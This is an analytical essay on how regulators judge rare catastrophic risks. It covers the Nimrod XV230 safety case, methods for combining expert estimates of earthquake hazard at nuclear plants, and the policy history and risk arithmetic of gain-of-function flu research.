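The Royal Air Force used the Nimrod, an aircraft developed from the 1940s Comet airliner, for patrols and reconnaissance. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct that carried very hot air. The fire started in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

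The danger had built up over 20 years. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969 and extended the hot-air system in about 1979. In about 1989 it added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which created a new way for fuel to escape near the hot pipes.

The Nimrod had a safety case, as military regulations required from 2002. BAE Systems, which had taken over the manufacturer, wrote most of it, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

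The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the crash. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He wrote that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

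Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only a rate above one in 100,000 hours. The hours flown before 1989 were also little help in estimating the risk from the new refuelling equipment.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", many of them needing further work, and 30 per cent "unclassified". These included the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, listed as hazard H73. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 as "tolerable". A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted everyone.

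In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the safety case. Very few of them knew it existed. They might have told its writers about the fuel leaks that had affected the aircraft since the 1970s.

Haddon-Cave named individuals at all three organisations, but also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, describes a target to cut military logistics costs by 20 per cent. In 1998 an internal team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people, and officials dismissed the warning as crew-room talk. The leader of the team responsible for the safety case also had to deliver the savings, and he gave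 the safety case less attention than he should have.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. He wanted the ministry to keep using safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", make them much shorter, and write them in-house with help from crews and maintenance staff.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad management. Her main criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. The writer of a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe, and usually works for a company that needs the regulator to agree.

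Supporters of safety cases largely accept that this is a danger. Habli and colleagues, who develop safety-case methods at the University of York, call it a credible criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of the bias.

Leveson would instead require companies to follow a specific process. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a safety engineers' mailing list about an article in that newspaper, she argued that a company following such a process cannot choose what it tells the regulator. But Boeing had a required process for the 737 MAX and still did not tell the FAA about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to react. Wilkinson adds that detailed rules also rest on a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe. Under a safety case, the company has to write this claim down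 and defend it.

Wilkinson proposes to counter confirmation bias with a regulator that rigorously challenges every safety case. QinetiQ had that role for the Nimrod, which shows that appointing a challenger is not enough. HSE was in a stronger position because it could keep a platform from operating, and its hundreds of Issue Notes show that it did find faults. A challenger needs that kind of power and the time and knowledge to use it.

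Another remedy is to make the writers record the arguments against their own case. Some engineers now keep a list of "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false, and note how they dealt with each. They may also write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. But the Nimrod's safety case also recorded its open hazards, and the ministry signed it off anyway. Recording doubts protects people only if somebody must resolve them before the system can operate, as with HSE's most serious notes.

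Hawkins and Haddon-Cave both want the writers of a safety case to start from what could go wrong. Under Hawkins's method, the writers stop after each layer of the argument, look for ways it could be false and deal with those before continuing. An independent reviewer then examines the result, and the operator updates it whenever the system changes. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump, which shows how it works but not whether it produces more accurate safety cases. BAE Systems had also listed hazards, including the fire that destroyed the Nimrod XV230, but the ministry's team was so sure the aircraft was safe that it misjudged that hazard.

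These remedies therefore reduce the problem Leveson describes but do not remove it. Her objection is strongest when the system is already in service and withdrawing it would be expensive, as with the Nimrod. A company that writes its safety case while still designing the system can change the design cheaply and has less reason to explain a danger away.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regulations took effect, so they cannot show whether the regulations made platforms safer.

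The best numbers come from HSE's 1995 evaluation, which added up the operators' own estimates of risk before and after their planned improvements, using the 13 safety cases that contained enough data. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the drop.

This is weak evidence that the regime saved lives. The figures are predictions by companies that wanted HSE to accept their safety cases, and nobody had counted actual deaths. HSE did not choose the 13 cases at random, and it had no comparison group of platforms without safety cases. HSE acknowledged that other changes after Piper Alpha, including new rules on emergency valves, could have produced some of the improvement.

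For the same evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. In the survey of workers, 72 per cent felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. Their confidence is not evidence that the platforms were safer, since the people responsible for the Nimrod had also been confident.

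The regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE had forecast costs of about £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion over 15 years and benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion. Only £1.1 billion of the benefits would come from preventing catastrophes, and the rest would come from fewer ordinary accidents. If the regulations had prevented only catastrophes, they would have failed a standard cost-benefit test. They might still have passed the ALARP test, since they would have cost about 1.4 to 2.2 times that £1.1 billion benefit.

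Later research has added little. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra for HSE, which found good support for the idea that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, but mixed views on whether they improve safety culture. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" because it consists mostly of interviews and accounts of individual projects. They add that researchers have not established whether most other safety methods work either. Safety cases have spread anyway, from nuclear power and railways to cars and medical devices, and OpenAI has written them for the training of AI models.

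Disasters are too rare for counting them to show soon whether safety cases work. No accident on a British platform has come close to Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is only slight evidence that the regime works. If there would be one such disaster every 25 years on average without safety cases, the chance of having none in 30 years would still be about 30 per cent. Injury statistics are more plentiful, but Wilkinson warns that they do not track the risk of a major explosion.

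## Combining expert estimates of earthquake risk at nuclear plants

Earthquakes strong enough to damage a reactor are also too rare for regulators to estimate their frequency by counting past ones, at least in the eastern United States. Written records there go back about 300 years and good instrument records only a few decades, but a regulator needs to know about shaking that may occur once in 10,000 years or even less often. The regulator therefore has to ask experts for estimates and combine their conflicting answers into a figure that engineers can use.

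Two large studies published in 1989 combined expert estimates of earthquake risk at many of the same nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, paid the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that the industry do its own study, so a group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to study 56 of those sites. Each study produced hazard curves, which show the probability per year that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. At most sites, Livermore's mean estimate was well above EPRI's. The medians were much closer, usually within a factor of two.

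### Why the studies disagreed

Livermore questioned 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur and five on how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. EPRI put its earthquake experts into six teams and had one group of analysts choose and weight three models of ground motion. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which also runs nuclear sites, examined both studies in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves at Department of Energy* (1992). Some experts had worked on both studies, and their inputs were broadly similar. According to a section of the guidelines, *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, the studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty.

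Greater uncertainty raises the mean even if the median stays the same. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. DOE put EPRI's 85th percentile at up to 3.5 times its median, and Livermore's ratio was about twice as large. By this formula, EPRI's mean would be about twice its median and Livermore's about six times its median, so Livermore's mean would be almost three times EPRI's even if the medians were equal. This is only a rough guide, because DOE found that EPRI's estimates did not follow such a curve closely.

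One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts accounted for part of the spread. This expert had adapted a model from data on western earthquakes, and other specialists questioned the assumptions and the method. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* notes that the expert's input could dominate the upper end of Livermore's results, especially for plants built on rock.

One expert can largely determine the mean of a group's estimates. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 5,000, which matches none of the five estimates. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96 per cent of that mean.

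Livermore's questionnaire also inflated the uncertainty. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the formula log *N* = *a* − *bm*, where *N* is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude *m*. Livermore asked its experts how uncertain they were about *a* and about *b*, as if the two were unrelated. Suppose an expert's best guesses are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which give an earthquake of magnitude 7 once in 10,000 years. If *a* could be as high as 3.5 and *b* as low as 0.8, combining these values gives one about every 126 years. But those values also give two earthquakes of magnitude 4 every year instead of one every ten years, and local instruments would have shown whether that was happening.

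Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993. The laboratory interviewed them in person, showed them the earthquake records, and asked directly how often they expected earthquakes of two specific magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank. This reduction and updated ground-motion estimates together cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking of 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity).

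The way Livermore asked its questions explained much of the gap. But the DOE working group thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty about ground motion, so EPRI was not necessarily right.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Opinion pooling is a mathematical rule that turns several experts' probabilities into one. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, or "linear pool". If expert *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

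*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*.

The geometric mean, or "logarithmic pool", instead multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

*P* ∝ *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × … × *pₙ*^*wₙ*.

The analyst does this for every possible outcome and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For a rare event, the rescaling makes almost no difference.

If one expert estimates a risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the equally weighted arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000 and the geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. If the second expert lowers the estimate to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean stays at about 1 in 2,000, but the geometric mean falls to 1 in a million. If any expert gives a probability of zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

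The arithmetic mean makes sense if the regulator thinks one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. The risk then has an even chance of being 1 in 1,000, and that possibility accounts for nearly all the expected harm. The geometric mean makes sense if both experts are trying to measure the same quantity and are as likely to be 30 times too high as 30 times too low, so their errors tend to cancel out.

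Each rule also has a logical flaw that the other avoids. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose two experts put the probability that a fault is active at 50 and 10 per cent, and then learn of evidence that is nine times as likely if the fault is active. Their probabilities rise to 90 and 50 per cent, which average 70 per cent. But if the analyst first averages the original figures, getting 30 per cent, and then applies the evidence, the result is 79 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 75 per cent either way.

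The logarithmic pool is flawed because its result depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose two experts both estimate a 50 per cent chance of no damage. One estimates a 40 per cent chance of minor damage and a 10 per cent chance of major damage, and the other reverses those two figures. Pooling all three outcomes logarithmically gives a 56 per cent chance of no damage, whereas the linear pool gives 50 per cent, the same as both experts.

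The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean can decide whether a plant is legal. In the earlier example of a plant where an accident would kill 1,000 people, one team of engineers expected 0.01 deaths a year, another expected 1, and the law allowed 0.1. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 0.5, five times the limit, but the geometric mean is 0.1, so the plant passes.

Regulators face a similar choice between the median and the mean when they summarise a hazard study. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their median equals their geometric mean. Sobel's revised figures for the Arkansas plant give a median probability of about 1 in 61,000 a year that shaking will exceed a quarter of g, and a mean of about 1 in 14,000. DOE needed figures for its own sites before anyone had fully explained the gap between the Livermore and EPRI results. *An Interim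 Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* based its procedure mainly on the medians because they were more stable, then raised them by a factor to reflect the uncertainty.

The median's stability is convenient for a regulator, but the median does not reflect how high the highest estimates are. If the aim is to limit expected deaths, the arithmetic mean is better, provided that the high estimates deserve the weight it gives them. When estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, as they did for engineered flu viruses and do for catastrophic AI risk, the regulator may not trust any pooled number.

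### The SSHAC procedure

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), with seven members, to find a better way of using experts. The committee did not try to decide which of the 1989 studies was correct. In Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, it concluded that such studies differed mainly because of their procedures, and it proposed four levels of effort:

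| Level | How the study collects opinions | Who combines them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst reads the published research | The analyst |
| 2 | The analyst also contacts the researchers and asks about their evidence | The analyst |
| 3 | The analyst also brings the researchers together to debate | The analyst |
| 4 | A panel of experts debates the evidence, and each member gives a full assessment | A facilitator, with the panel's advice |

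A minor, uncontroversial question needs only Level 1. Level 4 is for questions that are complex, disputed and important to the result. At every level, a named person or team takes responsibility for the final estimate, and other experts review the work, preferably while it is under way.

The procedure separates two roles that experts often confuse. A proponent argues for a particular theory, perhaps one they invented. An evaluator listens to the proponents, questions their evidence and decides how much weight each theory deserves. The same scientist may take both roles at different times, but the facilitator can remove a panel member who keeps acting as a proponent when they should be evaluating.

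Budnitz and colleagues did not expect the experts to agree on the science. When they tested the procedure in workshops on ground motion, the participants disagreed about which single model was best but gave very similar answers when asked to divide weights among all the models. Because experts can agree on how divided their field is even when they disagree about the science, the procedure asks each panel member first for a personal assessment and then for an estimate of what the whole scientific community would think if it had the same information.

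This also gives the facilitator a way to handle outliers. In one study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion a weight of one-fifth. Under the committee's approach, the expert first gets a chance to show that other specialists share the view. If only one specialist in a hundred does, the committee would give it a weight of one-hundredth.

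Dismissing a lone expert is dangerous because that expert is sometimes right, and the share of scientists who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. The current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), defines the goal as the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Under that definition, a minority view should count if its evidence is sound. The WTO's Appellate Body treated minority science similarly in the beef case.

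NRC rules require anyone who proposes a reactor site to address the uncertainty in its earthquake estimates, and the SSHAC procedure is an accepted way to do so. The original guidelines focused on Level 4, but the 2018 version gives more detailed instructions for Level 3, based on many completed studies. Analysts have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and for hazards other than earthquakes. This use shows that regulators find the procedure useful, but it is much harder to establish whether its estimates are more accurate, because checking them would take 10,000 years.

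### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed testing the experts instead. His method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), mixes the disputed questions with test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5 per cent of the time.

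With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low estimate, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the high estimate. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while an overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014.

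The analyst multiplies this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by making every range very wide. The product is the expert's weight in a linear pool, except that experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The second score usually varies much less between experts, so it would not make up for the overconfident expert's accuracy score, which is more than 4,000 times lower.

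Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them, but Colson and Cooke had used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When they set the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions and judged the result on the rest, Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. That would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

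This result depends on how Colson and Cooke scored the two methods. On the new questions, Cooke's weights were less well calibrated than equal weights but gave much narrower ranges, and the combined score counted both calibration and narrowness. A nuclear regulator who mainly fears underestimating a hazard might still prefer the wider ranges. An earlier test, published by the decision analyst Robert Clemen in 2008, was less favourable to Cooke's weights. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that they beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in five.

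The main objection is that the test questions may not resemble the disputed one. An analyst can test whether experts correctly estimate the shaking from a recorded magnitude 5 earthquake, but the dispute may be about a magnitude 7 earthquake in a place that has never had one. An expert could excel at the first task because the data are familiar, yet be no better than anyone else at the second.

Supporters of the method reply that the test measures how well experts judge the limits of their own knowledge. If half the true values fall outside an expert's 90 per cent ranges on measurable questions, the regulator has little reason to trust that expert's ranges on questions nobody can measure. Equal weighting assumes, without testing it, that the experts are equally reliable. These are good reasons to give less weight to experts who do badly on the test. They help less in choosing between two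 experts who do equally well on questions about ordinary earthquakes but have different theories of the largest ones.

### How a non-expert can choose between experts

Regulators often have to choose between experts without any test scores. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). An outsider usually cannot judge the technical claims directly, but can see whether one expert answers the other's objections while the other avoids them. This is weak evidence, since a quick debater may just have had more practice. The outsider can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, what qualifications each side has, how their peers regard them, and who gains from each answer.

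Goldman thought that past record might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A non-expert cannot tell in advance whether an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is correct, but can look at the sky on the day. Cooke's method applies the same idea with numbers. This approach works less well for rare disasters, because a non-expert may never see the prediction succeed or fail.

Counting how many experts agree can be misleading if some of them have simply adopted another's opinion. Suppose that a competent expert is four times as likely to call a fault active if it is active as if it is not, and four times as likely to call it inactive if it is inactive as if it is not. Five experts call a fault active, but four of them are repeating the fifth, their old professor, and would have done so whether or not the professor was right. Two others, working separately, call it inactive. The five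 opinions favour an active fault by only 4 to 1, while the two favour an inactive one by 16 to 1. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the fault is inactive at 80 per cent, even though most of the experts called it active. If the four had checked some of the professor's evidence themselves, their agreement would count for more.

The 1989 studies have the same problem. They shared some experts, so their similar medians are weaker evidence than they would be if separate groups had produced them. Budnitz and colleagues considered complete independence virtually impossible because seismologists use the same earthquake records. They would accept equal weights if the experts were equally credible and equally dependent on one another, which is one reason they wanted the whole panel to see all the data and models.

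But discussion makes it harder to tell whether experts agree because of the evidence or because they have influenced one another. The committee recorded the experts' estimates before, during and after one of its trial workshops, so readers can see how much each expert's estimates changed.

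## Research on engineered flu viruses and the choice between decision rules

Published estimates of the risk from engineered flu viruses differ by a factor of about 40 million, far more than the earthquake estimates did. With a gap that wide, different rules for deciding without an agreed probability lead to opposite answers.

### From two studies to a funding ban

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. That year two teams submitted papers describing altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered viruses might escape or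 that someone might copy the work to do harm.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board could not block publication, but in December it advised withholding key details (CIDRAP, *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*). It met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers, security information and unpublished data on the disease (NIH, 2012). The board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). CTV News reported that the majority thought nobody could misuse the information in the near term, but the six dissenters disagreed.

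In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on this work, which they extended to a year. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) notes that the United States had no general policy on such research at the time. In February 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding it, including that the virus could also arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein considers the condition about natural origin the most important, because a virus that would never arise naturally could cause a pandemic only through the research itself.

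In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1 and found old vials of smallpox that should have been destroyed decades earlier. One group of scientists called on researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until the risks had been measured. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to compare accurately with the risks. In October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

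Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and adopted a new review procedure. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the procedure covered research that enhances a pathogen so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish these reviews in advance and have senior officials sign the approvals. A broader policy of May 2024 required the benefits to justify the pandemic risk, but Epstein points out that it dropped the condition about natural viruses.

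That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen more dangerous properties. The National Institutes of Health then gave institutions until 30 June to review their projects (Elliott, 2025). The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

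The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. It does not ban privately funded research. A single independent body will review doubtful cases, and institutions that break the rules may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy is expected to start in mid-November, although one passage gives agencies until January 2027 to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension continues in the meantime.

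Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and thinks it covers experiments like those of 2011. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the ban could prove too lax or too strict.

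### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the pandemic risk from laboratory accidents. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens reported four infections of workers in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. The modelled chance that one such infection would spread around the world was 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

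They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Their published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake, because their minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year requires a pandemic that kills about 20 million.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied with a calculation for his own laboratory and concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years. The table breaks down the difference between the two estimates, with replies from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

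| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections was viral, and only 10 people have access to his laboratory | 14 | A record with no viral infections does not show that the rate is near zero |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of workers | 3 | Many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated, so this counts the benefit twice |
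| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The same objection applies, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8, even if everything works |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and workers may spread the virus before anyone detects it |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Nobody knows this about humans, and it undermines the reason for the research |

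The first reply applies the 3/*n* rule from aircraft testing. Having no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years rules out only infection rates above about 0.15 per cent, which is not much lower than the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

Fouchier's method has another weakness, not visible in any single row, which is that his precautions protect people only if the virus stays in his laboratory or leaves in a worker whom colleagues are monitoring. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless. Suppose that such a mistake infected someone in another building once in 100,000 years, and that one in 20 of these infections led to a pandemic. This route alone would cause a pandemic about once in 2 million years, roughly 16,000 times the rate Fouchier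 estimated.

The accident records are also a crude guide. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on four infections in laboratories of many kinds, and acknowledged that better-equipped laboratories may be safer. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include facilities at other containment levels, so the true rate in high containment may be higher. Fouchier's laboratory was probably much safer than average, but his letter does not support the conclusion that it was millions of times safer.

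He also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets might not do well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that this would reduce the benefits along with the risk. If only one in four such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials who used the findings to identify dangerous natural strains would be wrong three times out of four.

### One decision under four rules

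Suppose a regulator must decide whether one laboratory may do this research for a year, and that a pandemic would kill 20 million people. The pessimistic estimate of the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000, the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, so the expected toll is 2,000 deaths. Fouchier's optimistic estimate is 1 in 33 billion, so the expected toll is less than a thousandth of a death.

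The regulator also needs a figure for the benefit. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that the benefits count only if safer methods could not provide them. So, for illustration, we can assume that the research would save 100 more lives than safer research with the same funding.

Expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so the regulator first has to pool the two estimates. Maximin ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For minimax regret, the regulator calculates how many more lives each option would lose than the better option under each estimate, then picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. The last rule calculates the expected value for every probability between the two estimates, and permits or bans the research only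 if every probability in that range favors the same decision.

| Rule | If the research saves 100 lives | If it saves 1,500 lives | The rule permits it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, arithmetic mean | Ban | Permit | 1,000 lives |
| Expected value, geometric mean | Permit | Permit | About 1 life |
| Maximin | Ban | Ban | 20 million lives |
| Minimax regret | Ban | Permit | 1,000 lives |
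| Expected value across the range | No answer | No answer | 2,000 lives |

If safer research would save just as many lives, the work adds no benefit and every rule in the table bans it. The dispute about benefits therefore matters as much as the dispute about accidents.

A regulator can use expected value without an agreed probability, although the rule looks arbitrary here because changing how the regulator averages the estimates can reverse the answer. If the benefit is 100 lives, the research is worth permitting when the chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 200,000. A regulator using a weighted arithmetic mean should ban it if they give the pessimistic estimate more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. Fouchier needs to show that his laboratory is more than 20 times safer than the pessimistic estimate implies, or about 14,000 times safer if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figures are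 correct, but he does not have to defend a factor of 40 million.

Maximin would require banning the research even if everyone accepted Fouchier's estimate, which seems absurd. It also can't settle the choice if a ban could end equally badly. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, and if his research might help prevent one, banning it could also lead to millions of deaths. Gardiner's answer, discussed in the beef case, is to use maximin only when probabilities are unreliable and there is little to gain. The probabilities here are certainly unreliable, but the scientists disagree about how much there is to gain.

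The American policy of 2026 is close to maximin because it defines banned research by whether serious harm "could" result, with no minimum probability. Yet according to a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Reviewers could therefore apply either maximin or something like expected value, which may be why Lipsitch cannot tell whether the policy will be too lax or too strict.

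Minimax regret has a different problem, because adding an option can change the result even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose that, compared with a ban, permitting the research would save 1,200 lives on the optimistic estimate and lose 800 on the pessimistic one. The largest regret is 800 lives from permitting it and 1,200 from banning it, so the rule permits it. Suppose the regulator then also considers a wider ban that closes related laboratories. Compared with the original ban, this would save 500 lives on the pessimistic estimate and lose 1,000 on the optimistic one. The largest regret from permitting the research rises to 1,300, because the wider ban would be the best choice if the pessimists were right. The largest regret from the original ban stays at 1,200, so the rule now selects the original ban. A defender can say that regret only makes sense relative to real alternatives. The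 regulator would then have to fix its list of options before doing the calculation.

Calculating across the whole range avoids a false average but gives no answer in this case. It does show that the decision depends on which estimates are credible and how cautious to be. A regulator could then judge the research by its worst expected value in the range and ban it unless it saved more than 2,000 lives. This rule is cautious, but unlike maximin it becomes less strict as better evidence rules out the higher probabilities.

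### When waiting is worth it

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be better to wait before an irreversible step, even if taking it now looks worthwhile on average. Suppose again that the research saves 1,200 lives a year and that the regulator thinks the two estimates equally likely. The expected gain from permitting the research now is 200 lives a year, or 2,000 over ten years. But if a one-year study would reveal which estimate is right, the regulator could wait for the result and permit the research only if it confirmed the optimists' estimate. Waiting gives an even chance of saving 1,200 lives a year for nine years, or 5,400 lives on average.

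This assumes that permission is irreversible. If the regulator could permit the research now and stop it after the study, the expected gain would be 5,600 lives, slightly more than from waiting. A government can easily stop a grant, but other laboratories would still have any method already published. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for the first experiment of its kind than for one that repeats published work.

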